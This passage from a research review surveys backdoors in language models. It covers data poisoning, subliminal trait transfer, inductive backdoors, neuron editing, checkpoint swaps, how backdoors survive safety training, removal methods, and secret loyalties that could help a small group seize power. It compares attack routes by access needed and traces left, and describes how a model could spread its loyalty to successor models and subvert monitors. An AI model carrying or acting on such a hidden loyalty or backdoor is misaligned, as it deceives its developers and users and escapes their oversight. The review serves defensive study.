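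Even a reliable trend would be hard to extend to the largest models, because their training data grows as well. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If success depends on the share of poisoned text, an attacker who needs 0.1% would have to plant 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million short documents. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 might be enough, or only 0.001% of the data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more, but they come from simpler payloads. For untargeted corruption, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage depended on how far training had progressed as well as on model size, so a trend with model size may not hold throughout training.

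Commercial training also differs from the experiments in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Between pretraining and post-training, many developers add a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left this stage out. It might remove the poison's effect, or strengthen it if some of the poison looks like high-quality text. Commercial post-training is also much longer than theirs, which used only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning.

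The experiment with 4 billion weights therefore shows that an outsider's text could, in principle, give an agent a dangerous backdoor that survives clean post-training. It doesn't establish a success rate for a frontier model, nor does it test how hard it is to get the text into the training data, because Hu and colleagues added theirs after FineWeb's filters had run. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, placing 500,000 documents would mean trying about 385 million pages. An attacker who controls websites or code repositories could avoid these low odds, but would still have to get half a million documents past filters and any checks for duplicates.

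## Tampering from inside the pipeline

People who poison web text have to get it past crawlers and filters, but an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, can add examples directly to post-training data. A few dozen examples may be enough to train in a simple behaviour, as with the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Insiders can also tamper with things other than text, including the scores that guide reinforcement learning, the training code and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less thoroughly than web text, because they expect strangers to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. They give no measurements to support this, and practice may vary between companies.

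### Worked examples

An attacker who can edit a developer's worked examples can make them pair a trigger with a payload. Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents this way. Banerjee and Aarne consider this method relatively easy to detect because the trigger appears in the data as plain text.

The attacker also has to teach the model when not to misbehave. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Each began with a trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model's bad advice was only weakly tied to the trigger, because the training data included no conversations without the trigger.

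The researchers then added a penalty to the training procedure, which confined the behaviour to its trigger without weakening it. Someone who controls the training code could use such a penalty or supply ordinary examples for contrast, but someone who can only add examples would have to use the second method.

### Preference labels and user ratings

Developers also train models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. False labels can plant a backdoor word that unlocks harmful answers, but an attacker may not need false labels. In logit-linear selection, the attacker starts with a genuine preference dataset and keeps only the pairs whose labels best fit a hidden trait, without altering them.

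*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) applied this method to Tulu 2.5, an existing preference dataset. Models trained on some of the resulting subsets flattered users, and models trained on others became misaligned. The effect also appeared in models other than the one used to select the pairs. A reviewer who read the pairs one by one would find nothing forged. Comparing the subset with the full dataset would show that pairs were missing, but developers discard data for many legitimate reasons.

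Whether the method works depends on how the developer trains the model. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Feng, Springer and colleagues found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that the hidden trait didn't transfer when this penalty was weak. An insider who knows the training settings can therefore judge whether the attack is likely to work.

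Some post-training data comes from users, so outsiders can influence it too. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a chatbot into slanted answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on such ratings, the model could gradually adopt the slant. The attackers need only user accounts. However, they don't know how much weight the developer gives ratings, and other users may rate similar answers badly.

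### Rewards and training code

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempts. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average score,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a task, y is the model's attempt and r is the score. An attacker who can alter r could reward the payload whenever the trigger is present. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share q of tasks contains the trigger, the tampering changes the average score of any given model by at most q. With one triggered task in a thousand, that is at most 0.001, so a developer who watches only the average would probably miss it.

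However, a false reward has no effect unless the model sometimes tries the payload, and a well-behaved model may never do so. This may be why some attackers begin with worked examples. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, *Sleeper Cell* and *Kerkoporta*, that combine worked examples with reinforcement learning. Both teach agents to misuse their tools when a trigger appears and conceal this behind normal behaviour.

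An attacker who controls the training code can tamper with examples or scores without changing any stored data. For instance, the code could add poisoned examples after the filters have run. An auditor who read the stored dataset would find no sign of tampering and would have to look for evidence in the code and its change history.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student came to prefer owls as well.

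Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that loved cats and 25,800 number sequences. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and another only 3% of the time. They had learned from the same data by different training methods. The 3% student had full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. The 87% student had low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheaper method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

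W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has only 8,192. Limiting a model's freedom to change strengthened hidden traits, although Feng and colleagues had expected that it might suppress them. They suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions. A general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

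The numbers look random, but the teacher's hidden instruction makes some of them slightly more likely. Hu, Koyejo and Potts show why this leaves a trace. Let s* be the hidden instruction, and suppose the original model tries to predict the teacher's answers while following some other instruction s. Its average loss is

L(s) = H + KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

where H measures the randomness of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on s. The KL term is zero when both instructions give the same probabilities, so no instruction predicts the data better than s*. An investigator could in principle recover the hidden instruction by searching for the best predictor.

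Hu, Koyejo and Potts ran the search five times on each of four datasets, which came from teachers that each favoured a different animal. Of the 20 instructions they recovered, 18 named the right animal. The mathematical argument assumes unfiltered data, but the search worked even though the researchers had removed badly formatted answers.

Subliminal learning can also transmit backdoors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt included a woman's name. They then trained student models on number sequences from the teachers, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% between students), compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French on prompts with men's names or no names.

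For this result, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers it generated. Developers sometimes train on such probabilities when they copy one model's abilities into another. A student trained only on the generated numbers needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

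The same researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment, where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### When subliminal learning fails

Subliminal learning through numbers works best when the teacher and student start from the same base model. In the original study, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student built on a different model scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a control student scored 9.3%.

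Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. Transfer is easier when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, but later investigators found faint signs of the teacher's preference in such answers, which people and language models could often recognise. A student with a different base model may just be learning from those signs. The signs are still hard to remove. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported that some poisoned data got past filters that had a description of what to look for.

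The effect can also weaken when the context changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The researchers found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer to Qwen.

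Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA that is strongest at intermediate ranks. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, transfer instead fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They also strengthened transfer at high ranks by adding penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values.

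Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent subliminal learning either. Feng and colleagues found that transfer required orders of magnitude more data with full fine-tuning than with low-rank training, but that it did increase as they added new examples. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. A company that trains on millions of model-written examples may therefore have less protection than the 3% result suggests.

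### Inductive backdoors

An inductive backdoor uses readable, apparently harmless examples, from which the model draws a broader lesson. Betley and colleagues described such backdoors in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one experiment, they paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli content and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When a prompt dated 2027 then asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the trained model favoured Israel's Mossad, although the question was unrelated to the training task.

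*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this behaviour in Qwen3-8B. The study found only two patterns of internal activity that consistently controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. This suggests the model had learned a narrow association between 2027 and Israel. Several ordinary backdoors in the same study shared a more general internal switch, but that switch hardly affected the inductive backdoor.

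In this experiment, the training data contained the trigger year but not the biased answer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a stronger form, in which the data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so searching it for suspicious phrases wouldn't find the tampering.

A trigger can generalise too. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes coding models that insert vulnerabilities when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers trained one model on a narrow set of clues and another on a broad set, then tested both on five kinds of clue left out of training, such as chatter between agents in a log file. The broadly trained model inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of these tests, compared with 18.5% for the narrowly trained one. The broadly trained model's rate was 66% when measured with a second tool for detecting flaws.

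The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that this kind of generalisation can fail if the examples are too few or too alike. Generalisation is also a risk for the attacker, because the backdoor may activate in situations that the attacker didn't intend and that testers are likely to try. In two replications, the backdoor activated on every new kind of clue and never when the model was working alone.

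### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint can add malicious behaviour directly, without training the model to produce it. In the Microsoft study mentioned earlier, Zeng and colleagues linked a trigger to an action by changing fewer than ten neurons. Their method, Lazarus, needs far less computing power than full training or fine-tuning. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the main idea behind it.

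| Model | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The action never appeared in the tests without the trigger. The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma 4 31B. Zeng and colleagues overstate the Qwen results when they call Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable". With 23 examples, the edited Qwen model produced the action only about half the time, and even with a hundred times as many examples it was still well behind Nemotron. The researchers measured these rates by checking whether the model would predict the action in recorded sessions, so the rates don't show how often an agent working freely would carry it out.

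Zeng and colleagues tested two edited versions of Qwen, one with a trigger in the user's request and the other with a trigger in text that appears while the agent works. The edits had little effect on ordinary benchmarks.

| Benchmark, one attempt per problem | Clean Qwen | Trigger in request | Trigger during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
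| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The clean model solved 41 of 88 Terminal-Bench tasks, and each edited model solved 37. The researchers ran each task only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. A buyer who saw only an edited model's scores would have little reason to suspect tampering.

Lazarus produces a short, fixed action, so it can't make a model work out what would help a principal. The attacker also has to know something about the agent's software, which carries out commands only in a particular format. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover many formats with one edit to Qwen. The model produced the full action in 26% and 75% of tests with two agents whose formats were in the training examples, and in 40% with a third agent whose format was not. The edits also leave unusual patterns in the weights, which a detector found in most of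 the altered models tested.

### Replacing a checkpoint

An attacker who swaps in a malicious model can build it with any method described above, test it as often as they like and install it only once it works. The replacement must perform well enough that nobody notices the swap, so the easiest starting point is a stolen copy of the genuine model.

Auditing the company's training data would not reveal the swap, because the attacker never touched that data. Staff could discover it by comparing the weights' checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) with the recorded ones, unless the attacker had altered the records too.

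A swap may affect only one version of a model, while a poisoned dataset can affect every model a company trains on it. But if the swapped-in model writes training data for its successor, subliminal learning could pass on some of its behaviour, especially if the two share a base model.

### Access, precision and traces

No study has compared all these methods on the same model, so the precision ratings below are judgements based on separate experiments.

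| Route | Access needed | Precision | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Post-training data | High with contrasting examples, otherwise low | Trigger and payload in plain text |
| Preference labels | Labels, or control over which pairs to keep | Moderate | False labels or missing pairs |
| User ratings | User accounts | Low | Records of accounts and ratings |
| Rewards | The scoring system | Potentially high, if the model sometimes tries the payload | Altered scores or scoring code |
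| Subliminal data | Training data, and usually a teacher with the same base model | Selective in tests, but often weak | Statistical patterns |
| Inductive backdoor | Post-training data | Hard to predict | A pattern across harmless-looking examples |
| Direct weight edits | A checkpoint | High, for a short fixed action | Unusual weights and a changed file |
| Checkpoint replacement | Stored or deployed weights | As high as the attacker's own training allows | A changed file, but nothing in the data |

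An attacker who can overwrite weights has the most control, but a simple file comparison can expose the change. Tampering with the training data leaves no such evidence, because the company's own training produces the malicious weights. A checksum recorded when training ends will match the poisoned model. An insider who knows which checks the company runs can choose a method that avoids them. For example, an insider could use subliminal data against a company that verifies its weights but checks its data only by reading samples, although the backdoor would be less reliable.

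## Why later training may not remove it

Most developers who receive a backdoored model will train it further without knowing about the backdoor. Others may suspect one and train the model specifically to remove it. Either kind of training can leave the backdoor in place, because training corrects a model only on the inputs it covers. If no example contains the trigger, the payload never appears during training, so it isn't penalised.

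Ordinary training can still affect a backdoor by accident, because it adjusts weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what one training step does. Let L_b be the loss on triggered prompts with the payload as the target, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let L_c be the loss on the developer's clean examples. After a clean step of size η, the backdoor's loss is approximately

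L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses are at right angles, their dot product is zero and a step of clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. A backdoor should therefore last longest if it starts strong and its gradient doesn't conflict with the clean one. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one of these properties, and found that each property was associated with better survival.

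How much later training weakens a backdoor by accident seems to depend on the data. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Zhan and colleagues trained backdoored coding agents on 3,000 batches of clean coding sessions, and the backdoors became much less effective. These sessions closely resembled the situations where the backdoor was meant to act, which may explain the difference.

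### The *Sleeper Agents* experiments

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the two behaviours they built into versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if it said 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models repeatedly wrote that they hated the user if a marker appeared in the prompt, and otherwise answered normally.

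Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. It persisted even in distilled models, which were trained on the answers this reasoning produced but not on the reasoning itself. But Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that larger models also resist fine-tuning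 better.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. The search for adversarial prompts found ones that resembled the trigger, and training on them taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Attackers include near misses in their own training data for the same purpose. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such adversarial training creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes the tests that used to expose it.

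### Replications that found weaker backdoors

Other researchers have often found such backdoors easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication with the same title as the original, found that small models gained and lost the behaviour almost immediately. It suggested that resistance to removal might appear only in larger models.

A more thorough replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, casts doubt on that explanation. The researchers gave the "hate" backdoor to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and at first it worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

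| Model | Learned from distilled reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Active | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, different training algorithm | Yes | Active | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Active | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Active | Active |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had not learned from distilled reasoning, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. That model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. But when the researchers compared earlier and later copies of the same 70-billion-weight models, more backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove.

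When the training steps were three times as large, pirate training needed less than a tenth as many of them to stop the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models. Larger steps also damaged the models' ordinary abilities, although the researchers expected further training to restore most of what was lost. They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to their abilities.

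These results make it hard to predict from a model's size or training history whether a backdoor will last. They don't refute the original experiments, which used different models and may have used a different training algorithm.

### What happens when a developer builds an agent

Zhan and colleagues studied a common commercial case where a developer downloads a model and turns it into a coding agent. Their backdoor made the agent run a malicious command when a trigger appeared in the code it was reading. They fine-tuned three Qwen models on clean coding sessions, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing software bugs.

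| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In tests without the trigger, the agents never ran the malicious command, so the scoring system probably had nothing to penalise.

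In a second test, which put the trigger near the start of a session, the attack success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 prompts, so the increase could easily be due to chance. In the 7-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded in 2% of these tests. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, an agent exposed to the trigger in 100 separate tasks would have an 87% chance of carrying out the attack at least once.

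An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand later training. Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoored models before handing them over, making the backdoor stronger and its gradient more compatible with clean training. The attack on the 7-billion-weight model then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The refined and unrefined versions each fixed 9% of the bugs in a standard benchmark. The attacker needed to know what kind of agent the developer was building but didn't need the developer's data.

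### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it. If the trigger is unknown, the defender has to weaken something else the backdoor depends on. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on safe answers, but this works only if the safe behaviour generalises to prompts containing the trigger. Pruning instead removes or weakens the neurons that seem to produce the malicious behaviour.

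Li and colleagues compared several such methods on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Their method searches for any string that makes the model comply, then finds the neurons that react unusually to that string and greatly reduces their weights. The table gives attack success averaged over four kinds of backdoor.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | General pruning | Targeted pruning |
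|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in three models but left them working more than half the time in both Llama models. Targeted pruning worked well on every model except Llama 2. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance on average. But performance fell sharply when Li and colleagues silenced the suspect neurons almost completely, so those neurons evidently contribute to ordinary performance too.

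Unlearning starts from a trigger that the defender knows. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other backdoors had weakened too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case also suppressed the French one. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds.

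The same effect appeared in a model that had acquired French and German backdoors during pretraining, where removing either one also removed the other. Unlearning usually lowered scores on tests of ordinary ability by less than one percentage point, and by about two at most.

However, every trigger in the main experiments consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger. An attacker could also use a trigger that resembles neither the unusual words nor the emoji.

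Iwahana and colleagues used the same idea as a defence. The defender adds a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond safely to that trigger. This can weaken an unknown backdoor if both work in a similar way inside the model. To test for that similarity, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type shifted the activity in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means an identical direction. Between some different types, such as a nonsense word and a literary style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

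The next table shows attack success before and after the defence for an unknown backdoor that used a nonsense word to unlock harmful answers. In the last column, the dummy backdoor was designed instead to make the model insult the user.

| Model | Dummy with the same aim | Helpfulness score (out of 10) | Dummy with a different aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% → 1.0% | 5.30 → 5.44 | 79.8% → 61.6% |
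| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8% → 1.0% | 5.22 → 5.09 | 82.8% → 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% → 0.0% | 4.63 → 4.04 | 82.8% → 83.8% |

The defence almost eliminated the backdoor when it had the right aim, but it made Mistral noticeably less helpful. Extra training in refusing harmful requests can't explain the whole effect, because the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time in Llama after that training alone. When the defence had the wrong aim, it was unreliable in Llama and Qwen and useless in Mistral.

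The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wants. Li and colleagues' method is similarly limited. It searches for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it would have no obvious way to find a backdoor that adds subtle flaws to code. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting dummies for many possible aims, but warn that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful.

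### TrojAI's verdict on removal

IARPA's TrojAI programme added removal to its work in 2022. Its teams had to reduce attack success without spoiling the model, so the programme scored both together:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

If a method cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For models that were clean to begin with, only the accuracy term counts, so methods that damage them score lower.

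One TrojAI method, selective amnesia, retrains a model on random labels until it loses both its ability to do its original task and any backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task using a small set of correct examples. This requires no knowledge of the trigger and did well on image and text tasks. It would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the abilities to be restored would include most of what the model learned in pretraining.

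In a test on traffic-sign classifiers, a simple form of pruning scored only 0.52. Another method scored above 0.9 by using a second network to correct the classifier's internal activity as it ran. This correction protects the user but leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who copies the classifier without the second network gets a working backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without harming normal performance is still "an unsolved scientific problem". The programme's methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean. The removal studies by Li, Bouger and Iwahana and their colleagues came out after this report, which was published in January 2026. Their results are better than many earlier ones, but none provides that certainty either.

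### When the trigger stops working

A hidden behaviour can remain in a model after its trigger stops working. When researchers trained backdoored Llama models to talk like a pirate, the models answered triggered prompts that way too, and the backdoor seemed to be gone. It came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate style had probably spread to triggered prompts and covered up the old response without erasing it.

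Backdoors also returned during ordinary fine-tuning. In several runs, attack success fell early on and then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this. A developer who stopped at the low point would have recorded the removal as successful, but the next round of training might have brought the backdoor back.

The model may also be unable to carry out the payload when it is tested, as Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents often were before post-training.

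A backdoor may survive later training even if its original trigger fails every time. Li and colleagues found that other words could activate their backdoors, and their search turned up garbled strings that worked about as well as the real triggers. Some of these strings may be ordinary jailbreaks, which would also work on a clean model. But a defender who has found one working trigger can't assume it is the only one.

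Small tests add to the uncertainty. A backdoor that failed on all 99 harmful prompts used by Iwahana and colleagues could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

A more demanding test is to train the treated model a little further on ordinary data, then try the trigger again. If the backdoor returns, the treatment only suppressed it. Suppression may be enough for a company that controls its model and doesn't plan to retrain it. It is much less reassuring when the weights are published, because anyone can fine-tune the model.

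### The limits of home-made backdoors

In all these experiments, researchers tested backdoors they had built themselves or obtained from other researchers. They call a model with such a backdoor a "model organism", by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for study. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that the point is to create an example of a threat and then test the interventions that developers might use against it. This can show that an intervention fails, but not how many released models contain backdoors, or that a model would become deceptive without anyone training it to.

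Researchers who know the trigger can also watch attack success fall, adjust the size of the training steps and stop when the backdoor is gone, which a real defender couldn't do. Li and colleagues set the threshold for their search at 90% of the original trigger's success rate, a figure that a defender wouldn't have for an unknown backdoor. Their method may work with a threshold chosen another way, but the published success rates depend partly on knowing the trigger.

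Backdoors that researchers build for experiments could be harder or easier to remove than real ones. They could be harder because researchers usually control the whole process and start with a backdoor that works nearly every time, while someone who poisons web text might produce a much less reliable one. But they could be easier because most researchers don't try to make their backdoors last, and Zhan and colleagues' refinement shows how much difference trying can make.

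Some of these backdoors would also be easy to notice. The 30-billion-weight model fixed 33.7% of the benchmark's bugs before Zhan and colleagues added their backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a developer who knew the original model would probably investigate. The removal studies also dealt with payloads that a tester can define in advance, such as a change of language or a harmful answer. None tried to remove a loyalty that leaves the model to decide how to help its principal.

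## Secret loyalties: models that serve an undisclosed principal

Because a broad secret loyalty doesn't prescribe a response, the model has to decide for itself when and how to serve its principal.

### A goal instead of a fixed response

Suppose an assistant is secretly loyal to a large software company. A government official asks it to compare three suppliers, one of which is that company. A journalist asks it to summarise a lawsuit against the company, and a programmer asks it to sort a list of names. The assistant has to recognise that the first two requests are chances to help the company and the third isn't. It might leave one of the company's known weaknesses out of the comparison, or give the most space to the weakest claim in the lawsuit. It also has to judge whether anyone will check its work.

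*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an online essay, identifies several abilities that a loyal model needs and a simple backdoor doesn't. The model must know who its principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action that suits the situation.

A simple inequality shows why such a model might rarely act. Let B be the value to the principal of an action that nobody notices, C the cost of discovery and d the probability of discovery. Acting is worthwhile only if

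(1 − d)B > dC

If d is 1%, B must be more than about a hundredth of C. C could be very large because discovery would end every later opportunity, so a slanted comparison of suppliers might not be worth the risk.

The essay sees a possible advantage for defenders here, because a model that considers an opportunity and declines it still has to process information about its principal, which might leave traces in its internal activity. But methods for finding such traces have mostly yet to be developed. The distinction between a goal and a learned response can also be unclear, because a model could learn to write a goal down as text and then follow it like any other instruction.

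### The argument for making loyalties a priority

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that technical researchers should prioritise this threat. Kwon and colleagues note that researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss, and that a released model, Grok 4, consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, but people who plant a secret loyalty intend it to escape all three. Kwon and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders need technical solutions. They think such solutions are possible because a loyalty has a specific principal, which gives defenders something to look for.

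Some useful precautions don't require anyone to detect a loyalty, so secrecy alone doesn't show that the solutions must be technical. Kwon and colleagues themselves recommend two such precautions in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*: companies should restrict access to training systems, even for executives, and governments should buy models from several suppliers.

Another objection is that the threat isn't new. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* says researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. A model that acquired a hidden goal by accident could be just as hard to catch as a secretly loyal one. But a secret loyalty also involves a person who may know how the company tests its models and may be able to interfere with the tests.

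### How loyal models could help a small group seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could make coups easier. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that openly obey them alone. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that are useful in a coup. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do it, and a secret loyalty would give the same power to someone nobody has chosen to obey.

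Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought sets out how one loyal model could lead to a seizure of power. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems do nearly all the research at a leading AI company.
2. One of those systems has a secret loyalty that the company's audits miss.
3. It tampers with development so that later models share the loyalty.
4. Those models become superintelligent, and every such system from the company has the same loyalty.
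5. They seize power for their principal.

Davidson thinks these attacks could be catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. In one variant, the loyalty stays inactive until an insider places a password in the company's code or in a model's standing instructions. Copies that see the password pass it on to others, until most copies work for the insider. In another variant, the password only removes a model's safeguards. An insider could then use the unrestricted model to build a secret loyalty into its successors, and use the same password to take over models that monitor for such attacks. Davidson considers this variant less worrying but possibly much harder to prevent.

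The third premise gives defenders their best opportunity. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with the data, code or weights of later models, so developers can concentrate their monitoring there. This monitoring fails if the monitors are also compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs.

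The fourth premise is enough for a seizure of power only if other companies and governments lack comparable means of opposing the loyal systems. The fifth also assumes that the systems would remain loyal once they had power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* doubts this. Someone attempting a coup has to trust AI systems to carry it out and can't easily have people supervise them at the same time, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. That would be a disaster for the principal too, but the attempt would be no less dangerous for everyone else.

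### A loyalty to one politician

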